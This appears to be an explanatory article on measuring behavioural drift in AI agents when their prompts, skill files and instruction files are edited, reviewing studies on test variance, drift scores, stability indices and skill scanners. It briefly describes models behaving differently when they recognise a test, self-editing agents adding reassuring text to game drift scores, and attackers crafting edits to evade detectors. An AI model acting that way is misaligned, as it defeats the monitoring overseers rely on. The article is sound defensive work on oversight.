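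Repeated runs are still necessary, because they show how much the results vary when nothing has changed. Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, ran twelve set-ups ten times each on the same 500 coding tasks. The best and worst scores for the same set-up differed by 2.2 to 6.0 points. Turning the model's randomness setting to zero didn't remove the variation. In one pair of runs, the model's reasoning matched for 93 tokens (words or parts of words) and then differed by a phrase. The agent then searched different places in each run and solved the task in only one.

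They calculate that detecting a one-point change takes about 36 complete runs of the 500 tasks, and a two-point change about nine. A team can measure the variation in its own tests by comparing the baseline with itself, which Kaplan (2026) calls a null test in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*. If two batches of runs under identical instructions differ by four points, a four-point drop after an edit is little evidence that the edit changed the agent's behaviour.

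### What studies of prompt edits have found

Early research on this kind of testing mostly addressed changes in the model. In *(Why) Is My Prompt Getting Worse?*, Ma, Yang and Kästner (2023) examined what happens when a company silently updates the model behind a prompt, using toxic comment detection as a case study. They argued that ordinary regression testing would have to change because people define a correct answer differently, prompts are brittle, and the same request can produce different answers. The research agenda *From Prompting to Engineering* (2026) still treats the definition of a regression as an open problem.

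In *CASPER*, Muse, Briand and colleagues (2026) tested a small coding agent on 500 tasks before and after each of two prompt edits that its developers had made. One edit mainly reworded the instructions on when and how the agent should submit its work, and the success rate fell from 56.4% to 50.6%. The other replaced a strict format for commands with a more flexible one, and the success rate rose from 37.8% to 62.4%, although it fell in 12 of 60 groups of similar tasks.

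Muse and colleagues appear to have run each version only once. The fall of 5.8 points is about as large as the widest gap that Bjarnason and colleagues found between identical runs, so it is probably real but could be partly luck. Some of the 12 groups may also have got worse by chance, since some had only five tasks and one extra failure was enough to count as getting worse. But after a rise of almost 25 points, few teams would have looked for tasks that the edit had broken.

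Muse and colleagues designed their method for teams that can't run every task. It runs up to four tasks from each group under the new prompt and predicts which groups now have worse results, so that testers can examine those first. For the two prompt edits, its ranking scored 27% to 49% better than a random order.

Skill files can break tasks as well as fix them. Tank and Nama gave three agents 486 office tasks each, once without skill files and once with each of three sets. Across all comparisons, the skills fixed 553 failures and broke 324 tasks that the agents had solved without them. With one set, an agent's pass rate on spreadsheets rose by only one percentage point, but 45 tasks went from fail to pass and 41 from pass to fail. Because the agents attempted each task only once per condition, many of those changes may be random. Only three of the 18 comparisons showed a reliable overall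 effect after a correction for multiple comparisons.

Some tasks broke even though the agent never opened a skill. Tank and Nama attribute 14 of 81 new failures on questions about financial documents to the short skill descriptions that the agent always sees. On one question about customs duties, the agent gave the same wrong answer with all three sets. It had read none of the skills, but two of the descriptions contained the words "revised" and "customs". A project that edits a skill's description should therefore also test tasks that don't use the skill.

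An edit can also shift an agent's judgement without changing its decisions. Lin and Liu (2026), in *Instruction Bleed*, studied an agent that scores job advertisements against a candidate's CV. They added one irrelevant job category to a shared rules file and ran the agent three times on each of 12 advertisements. The average score for how well the CV matched rose by 0.17 on a five-point scale (uncertainty range 0.03 to 0.31). No recommendation changed, so a test that checked only recommendations would have missed the shift.

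This is a small study of one agent and one model, and Lin and Liu measured the score most closely connected to the table they had edited. The result is still a reason to record scores as well as decisions. They also surveyed four open-source agent systems and found that none automatically tested how its prompts affected the agent's behaviour.

Bhardwaj turns each run into a "fingerprint" that records, among other things, which tools the agent used and how it reasoned. In one experiment, comparing fingerprints detected 86% of changes, while comparing pass rates detected none. But a difference between fingerprints shows only that behaviour has changed, and most edits are supposed to change it, so a person still has to decide whether the new behaviour is acceptable.

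### Removing lines one at a time

When tests show a drop in performance, the team needs to know which edits caused it. The obvious method is line-by-line ablation, which means removing one line at a time and rerunning the tests. Anthropic used it to trace a 3% drop in Claude Code's performance to a length limit. Jarmak points out that the result applies only to the configuration tested. With different instructions around it, the same line might matter more, less or not at all.

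Ablation can miss two lines that give the same protection, just as it can miss two that do the same harm. Suppose the charity's instructions contain the lines "Never send donors' details to an outside firm" and "Ask a manager before sending anything outside the charity". If a tester removes either one, the other still protects the donors and the test shows no change. A team trying to shorten the file could conclude that neither line matters and delete both, causing a harmful cumulative shift through its own testing. The team can avoid this by deleting one line at a time and repeating the tests on the shortened file before deleting another.

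Testing a pair of lines properly takes a factorial design, with four versions of the instructions: one with both lines, one with neither and two with one line each. If the pass rate is 90% with either or both lines and 85% with neither, confirming that the lines interact takes about 1,250 runs of each version. That is 5,000 runs in all, nearly four times as many as detecting the five-point drop itself.

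There are too many pairs to test them all, so Lin and Liu suggest testing a sample that favours pairs close in meaning. A first step that needs fewer tests would be to restore a whole group of related rules, such as all those about testing, to its baseline wording and see whether the drop disappears. This can find several small losses together.

### What the tests miss

Tests can find only the problems somebody thought to test for, as OpenAI learned when it launched a flattering model without a test for flattery. A single overall score can also hide a problem that the tests did cover. In a preliminary experiment, Kaplan tested seven traits in models trained on harmful advice. The models had shifted clearly on two traits, but the overall score didn't change.

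Teams can reduce these gaps by writing at least one task for each important rule in the baseline and reporting the results rule by rule. *Risk-based test framework for LLM features in regulated software* (2026) recommends a fixed set of tests that covers the main uses and past failures, rerun whenever the model, the prompt or the underlying documents change. The tests check for new factual errors, weaker refusals and leaks of sensitive information, rather than requiring identical answers. In the charity's case, they would reveal the leak only if one task included a donor's details and an outside recipient.

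Rare failures are harder to catch. If an agent fails on one task in a thousand, 680 randomly chosen tasks have about an even chance of including a failure, and a 95% chance requires about 3,000. A tester who suspects a particular trigger can write a task that contains it, but that doesn't help with triggers nobody has thought of.

If people keep adjusting the instructions until a fixed set of tests passes, the tests gradually stop representing other work. The usual answer is to hold back some tasks that the editors, including any agent that edits its own files, never see. Tank and Nama mention two systems that use held-out tasks to decide whether to accept a change. GRASP accepts a new skill only if the losses stay within a set budget, and RSEA accepts an update only if performance doesn't drop. A budget for each skill, like any limit on single edits, still lets small losses add up, so the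 team should apply the budget to the total loss since the baseline.

A change in the model can alter test results even when nobody has edited the instructions. Kaplan cites a study by Kirgis and colleagues that tested ChatGPT-5 twice, two months apart, under the same model name, and found that the balance between harmful and helpful behaviour in long conversations had reversed. A team should therefore retest the baseline instructions alongside the current ones instead of relying on earlier scores. The earlier scores are still useful, because if the baseline now scores lower than it did then, the edits did not cause that drop. Badagi, Sen and colleagues (2026), in *AI Assurance*, recommend running prompt tests continuously for this reason, not only before a release.

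Tests can also miss a change in behaviour if they run the agent with different settings from those used in deployment. Kaplan trained a model on increasing amounts of harmful medical advice. When the model reasoned before answering, its answers looked normal even after training in which three-quarters of the advice was harmful. With reasoning switched off, its answers got steadily worse as the harmful share grew. Kaplan changed the model through training rather than edited instructions, but a team could easily create the same mismatch by testing an agent with long reasoning and then running it with less to save money.

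A model may also behave better when it recognises a test. If it follows the rules in every test under both versions, the comparison will show no difference, even if its behaviour in real use has changed. Kaplan checked for this and found that answers to the most test-like questions had shifted at least as much as answers to the others, but couldn't rule the problem out. Tasks copied from the agent's real work, with ordinary file names and untidy requests, should be harder to recognise as tests.

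Monitoring the agent in use largely avoids the problem, because the tasks are real. The invented project could count how often its agent runs the full test suite each week, and the charity could log every outside recipient. Monitoring can also reveal situations that no tester foresaw. But it finds harm only after the harm has begun, and a small team collects evidence slowly. If an agent does twenty tasks a day, the team would need about five weeks after a change to detect a five-point drop in the overall pass rate, even if the work stayed the same.

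## Measuring drift with a score

Behavioural tests can take hundreds of agent runs to detect a small change. A *drift metric* measures how far instructions or behaviour have moved in a given direction. If a program could compute a reliable drift metric from the files alone, checking every edit would be practical. The closest published work on instruction files is by Leshin and colleagues, who score how much an edit to a skill file increases one trait, the tendency to seek sensitive data such as passwords.

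### Scoring one edit

The method uses an *embedding model*, a program that turns a text into a long list of numbers called a vector. Texts with similar meanings get similar vectors, and you can picture each vector as a point in space. The chosen model produces 4,096 numbers per text and accepts an instruction about what to focus on, here credentials and private data.

1. Turn the file before the edit and the file after it into two vectors, and scale each to length one.
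2. Subtract the "before" vector from the "after" vector. The difference points in the direction in which the edit moved the text.
3. Scale the difference to length one as well, so that only its direction counts and its size does not.
4. Label a collection of edits from −1 (much less inclined to seek sensitive data) to +1 (much more inclined), and fit a regression that predicts the label from the scaled difference.

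The regression produces a list of weights, *w*, and a constant, *b*. For a new edit with scaled difference *d*,

*score* = *w* · *d* + *b*

where the dot means multiplying matching numbers and adding up the results. A positive score means that the edit moved the file towards seeking sensitive data.

To get examples, Leshin and colleagues took 63 public skill files and wrote a new version of each that clearly strengthened or weakened the trait. For five files they wrote one version of each kind, which made 68 pairs of an original and a new version. They labelled some pairs themselves and corrected a language model's labels for the rest. They predicted each pair's score using a regression fitted to the other 67.

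| Method | Correct direction |
|---|---|
| Keyword rules | 63.2% |
| Trait score | 91.2% |
| GPT-5.4, asked whether the edit raised or lowered the trait | 100% |

The trait score also ranked the edits by severity in a similar order to the labels, with a rank correlation of 0.82, where 1 is a perfect match. It got six pairs wrong, all with scores close to zero, so a user could treat such scores as uncertain. The keyword rules did worse partly because an instruction that protects credentials and one that collects them contain the same word.

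With 68 pairs, the true accuracy could be from about 82% to 96%. The choice of pairs is a bigger problem. Every "after" version was synthetic and differed clearly from the original, whereas most real edits have nothing to do with sensitive data. The method gives even a corrected typo a positive or negative score, and the 91.2% accuracy doesn't measure how often such edits would raise an alarm. The paper's examples also add text, while the invented project lost its test rule through rewording and deletion. Detecting that loss would require scoring a different trait, with its own labelled examples.

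GPT-5.4 made no mistakes on the same pairs, so a project that edits its instructions three times a week would do better to ask a language model. Leshin and colleagues suggest the same when a high-stakes decision depends directly on the result. But their method is fast and gives identical scores for identical texts, which suits frequent monitoring of many agents. They tried it on a working Hermes agent, and the score changed most when a skill gained substantial instructions for remote logins and setting up virtual machines. That edit deserved a second look, but one example doesn't show how many edits the score missed.

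### Adding scores over many edits

Leshin and colleagues propose tracking a skill file over time by adding up the scores between successive commits and treating the total as the file's current level of the trait. They call this a heuristic and report no test of it.

The total can be misleading because of step 3. Suppose a vector has two numbers, the first for how formal a text is and the second for everything else, and the score is the first number of the scaled difference. (This example skips the scaling in step 1 to keep the numbers round.) A file starts at (0, 0), moves to (16, 12) after one edit, and then moves to (9, 12) after a second.

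| Versions compared | Difference | Length | Scaled difference | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First and second | (16, 12) | 20 | (0.8, 0.6) | +0.8 |
| Second and third | (−7, 0) | 7 | (−1, 0) | −1.0 |
| First and third | (9, 12) | 15 | (0.6, 0.8) | +0.6 |

The scores of the two edits add up to −0.2, which suggests that the file has become slightly less formal. But the file has become more formal, and the direct comparison gives +0.6. Without step 3, the two edits would contribute 16 and −7, and their total of 9 would equal the direct difference.

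The total therefore depends on how people divide their work into commits. If one person makes a file more formal in a single edit and a colleague undoes this in two, the scores are +1, −1 and −1, which add up to −1 even though the file is back to its original wording. Each edit also adds the constant *b* to the total, so a hundred irrelevant edits add 100 times *b*.

A project could avoid both problems by scoring the current file directly against the approved baseline, but unrelated changes would then dilute the score. A file that has moved 3 units towards formality and 4 units in other ways scores 0.6. If ordinary maintenance increases the 4 to 40, the same 3 units give a score of less than 0.08. Dropping step 3 would prevent the dilution, but the project would have to refit and test the regression, because the published one was fitted to scaled differences.

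Leshin and colleagues also combine the skills into a risk for the whole agent. If *p*ᵢ is the probability that skill *i* causes a violation, the chance of at least one violation is

*R* = 1 − (1 − *p*₁)(1 − *p*₂)…(1 − *p*ₙ)

Many small risks can make *R* high, so the researchers weight each skill by how often the agent uses it. With that weighting, if a skill with a 50% risk accounts for one use in a hundred and the other skills are safe, the agent's risk is only 0.7%. This may be reasonable for minor faults, but a rarely used skill can still do serious damage.

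### The Agent Stability Index

*Agent Drift* (Rath, 2026) proposes the Agent Stability Index, a score based on what agents do. It is meant for groups of agents that work together and combines twelve measures in four categories.

| Group | Weight | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| Response consistency, *C* | 0.30 | Similar answers to equivalent requests, similar reasoning, confidence that matches accuracy |
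| Tool use, *T* | 0.25 | Which tools the agents use, in what order and with what settings |
| Coordination, *I* | 0.25 | Agreement between agents, messages needed to hand over a task, keeping to assigned roles |
| Behavioural boundaries, *B* | 0.20 | Length of answers, new kinds of error, how often a person has to step in |

Each measure runs from 0 to 1, where 1 means perfectly stable, and each letter below is the average of its group's three measures:

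*ASI* = 0.30*C* + 0.25*T* + 0.25*I* + 0.20*B*

The first 20 interactions are the baseline. A program then computes the index over windows of 50 interactions and raises an alarm when the index stays below 0.75 for three windows in a row.

The baseline doesn't move, but averaging twelve measures can hide a large change in a few of them. If all three measures of tool use fell from 1 to 0 and the other nine stayed at 1, the index would be exactly 0.75, which is not below the limit. An agent that only stopped running tests would lower the index much less. The index also falls when an edit improves behaviour, because it measures stability and not quality.

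Rath reports a task success rate of 87.3% for stable systems and 50.6% for drifting ones. These figures come from 847 simulated workflows, not deployed agents, although the paper's list of limitations mentions data from enterprise applications. The simulation also supplied the labels for right and wrong answers. Rath also reports that drifting systems needed about three times as much human intervention, but this result is partly circular because the index counts interventions. The twelve measures are useful to log, but the weights and the 0.75 limit still need testing on real agents.

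### Scores tested on real edits

No published study from 2026 appears to have tested a drift score on real instruction files with known harmful shifts. A few have applied related scores to real edit histories.

Huang, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *How Agent Skills Evolve*, collected 750,898 commits to skill files and identified 876 meant to improve security. They ran two security scanners on the files before and after each of these 876 commits and counted the serious warnings. With Cisco's scanner, the count fell after 133 commits, rose after 110 and stayed the same after 633. With Snyk's, it fell after 95 and rose after 64. Either the edits achieved little or the scanners missed the improvement, and the counts don't show which. An alarm that went off whenever Cisco's count rose would have flagged 110 edits meant to make the skills safer.

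Similarity scores can miss small edits. Ciziks, Meirelles and Gerosa (2026), in *Exploring Semantic Stability Across Reviews in the Linux Kernel*, used an embedding model to compare the first and last submitted versions of functions in Linux patches. The 2,501 functions that had changed had an average similarity of 0.990, where 1 means identical. Unrelated functions scored 0.909, so the useful part of the scale is narrow. The researchers think that averaging over a whole function hides a small but important edit, though they can't rule out that reviewers had preserved each function's purpose. Averaging could also hide a change from "full" to "relevant" in a long AGENTS.md. Step 3 of the trait method enlarges such a small difference, but it would also enlarge any irrelevant part of it.

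Comparing files rule by rule avoids the averaging. *MicroVerse* (Ng, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) did this in a simulation where 25 agents competed for water and could rewrite their own identity files. A program compared each agent's final moral boundaries with the original ones. To avoid counting paraphrases as changes, it treated a removed line and an added line as the same boundary if they shared at least 80% of their combined vocabulary and had a similar enough text order. By that standard, changing only "full" to "relevant" in the original test rule would count as a paraphrase, so a program with a strict similarity limit can still discard an edit that changes what a rule requires.

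*From Code Review to Code Critique* (2026) describes a score from 0 to 100 for how far an AI-written code change departs from what the developer wanted. A language model lists what the diff does, and the system compares the list with the developer's intent. This could have helped with the second edit to the test rule, which was described as leaving the meaning unchanged. But the system compares each diff only with the intent behind that diff, so a series of edits that each did what was intended would score well no matter how far the file had drifted.

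The best evidence on cumulative edits comes from testing how models behave. In *Agent Skill Evolution*, Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) compared the first and last versions of 2,608 skill files, typically two commits apart. They picked out added or deleted rules that named something concrete, such as a command. They then wrote requests that called for each rule and checked whether models followed it under each version. In 80 tasks where agents could run commands, adding the rule made them take the required action 16 to 36 percentage points more often, depending on the agent.

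Deleting a rule lowered compliance in single answers by 27 to 33 points. Even when the deleted rule was a duplicate, compliance fell by 12 points, though this is based on only 27 deletions. Revisions that changed only prose or examples moved compliance with the existing rules by less than 2 points. A text score that reacts to any change in wording would therefore flag many edits that barely affect behaviour. However, the researchers studied ordinary revisions and rules that a program could check easily. A shift from "always" to "usually" would be harder to measure.

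### Text-based and behaviour-based scores

| | Text-based score | Behaviour-based score |
|---|---|---|
| Cost | A model or program processes each version once | The agent has to do many tasks |
| Repeatability | Identical each time with a fixed embedding model | Varies between identical runs |
| Common false alarms | New wording that doesn't affect the agent | Chance, or a change in the model |
| Common misses | Small decisive edits, and changes outside the scored files | Situations that no task covers |

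In *Skill Issue*, Kozyrev, Kozyrev and Podkopaev (2026) paid an average of $0.84 per attempt at a task by a coding agent, and longer tasks cost more. In *Can You Trust Your Finance Agent?*, Galeone, Park and colleagues (2026) ran an unchanged financial research agent seven times on the same 18 questions, at about $29 to $34 per run. The agent met between 105 and 123 of the 149 marking criteria per run. At least 15 criteria changed from met to unmet, or the reverse, between each pair of consecutive runs they compared.

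Some scores computed from files aren't repeatable, though. *SWE-Prometheus* (2026) rated how well ten code repositories were managed, then rated them again without changing anything, and five of the scores changed.

A text score can also return to normal before the agent does. Tallam (2026), in *Layered Mutability*, edited an agent's self-description to favour quick, decisive answers, let the agent accumulate memories, and then restored the original description. A second model rated how strongly the agent's answers showed the new style. The rating was 2.0 initially, 7.0 after the edit and 5.4 after the restoration, so about two-thirds of the shift remained. A score computed from the description alone would have shown a complete recovery.

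That experiment used only five tasks and one family of models. In a larger follow-up, Tallam could not separate the effect of the memories from that of giving the model any extra text. Still, a project should check the agent's behaviour after undoing an edit as well as after making one.

### Where to set the alarm

The limit for behaviour has to be larger than the normal variation between runs. Judging from the seven runs by Galeone and colleagues, two single runs would have to differ by about 18 criteria, or 12 percentage points, before chance became an unlikely explanation. Averaging seven runs of each version would reduce the required difference to 4 to 5 points, at a cost of about $220 per version.

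Some teams look for a trend instead. *The Kitchen Loop* (2026) describes a system that improves a codebase in repeated rounds and treats a decline in the pass rate over three or more rounds as a warning. If results vary only by chance, four readings in a row will each be lower than the last one time in 24, so a team that checks every week should expect some false alarms.

For text, the main difficulty is that harmful edits are rare. *SkillGate* (2026) tested scanners on 1,500 harmless skill files. Two scanners that matched suspicious patterns flagged 50.4% and 17.4% of the files, while SkillGate's own system flagged 1.13%. If those rates held for edits and one edit in 1,000 was harmful, reviewers would get about 174 false alarms for each harmful edit at the 17.4% rate, and about 11 at 1.13%.

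Raising the limit reduces false alarms but increases misses. In *MaliciousSkillBench* (2026), a detector that found 95.6% of malicious skills also flagged 62.4% of harmless ones. A version of Cisco's scanner flagged 1.1% of the harmless skills but found only 2.5% of the malicious ones. Yet in *The Devil Wears Markdown* (2026), Cisco's scanner found 73 of 80 malicious skills and flagged 33 of 60 harmless ones. The two tests used different settings and files, so a project can't simply copy a limit from someone else's results.

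Combining several scanners doesn't solve the problem either, because they often disagree. *After the Party* (2026) looked at 61,990 skills in a public registry that three scanners had all checked. At least one scanner flagged 24,148 of them, but only 446 were flagged by all three. A project would have a great deal to read if it acted on every warning, but could miss most of the problems if it waited for all three scanners to flag a skill.

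Narrower checks can raise fewer false alarms. *Skill Drift Is Contract Violation* reports that checking every web address and version number in a skill raised false alarms 40% of the time. A program that first identified which details the skill depended on raised none in 599 harmless cases, and its best version still found 76% of the real problems. A project could similarly score a few important rules separately instead of giving the whole file one score.

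To choose a limit, a team could score its last fifty ordinary edits and count how many each possible limit would flag. For a short file, a limit that flags one edit in ten may be acceptable. The team should apply a second limit to the distance from the approved baseline. A cumulative sum (cusum) could add up smaller movements, as long as the scores it uses still reflect the size of each edit.

### When the score becomes a target

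Kozyrev and colleagues used programs that repeatedly rewrite a skill file and keep the versions with better scores. In a preliminary experiment, one score counted facts about the repository that a program could verify. Rewriting raised it from 0.178 to 0.486 on tasks the programs had not used, but an agent with the new file solved two of six test tasks, the same number as with a generic checklist. Another score, which rewarded completeness and a practical tone, rose from 0.300 to 0.387, and the agent solved one of the six tasks. Six tasks are too few to show that the second file did harm, but the higher scores didn't guarantee that the agent would solve more tasks.

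This is an example of Goodhart's law, that a measure stops being a good one once people aim for it. Nobody in the experiment was trying to deceive anyone. An agent that edits its own files and is rewarded for low drift scores could likewise learn to add reassuring sentences that don't affect what it does. Tallam expects a related problem when people monitor some parts of an agent more closely than others: a stable self-description stops being good evidence of a stable agent if the agent's memory can change its behaviour instead.

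Leshin and colleagues warn that a malicious person could in principle use their method to design edits that escape detection, and they leave robustness against such people to future work. Their score uses a fixed vector and gives identical results each time, which makes it easy to audit but also predictable to anyone who has a copy of the scoring program. A project can reduce this risk by denying the people and agents who edit the files access to the program. It should also use high scores only to decide what to reread first, and never skip reviewing an edit because its score is low.
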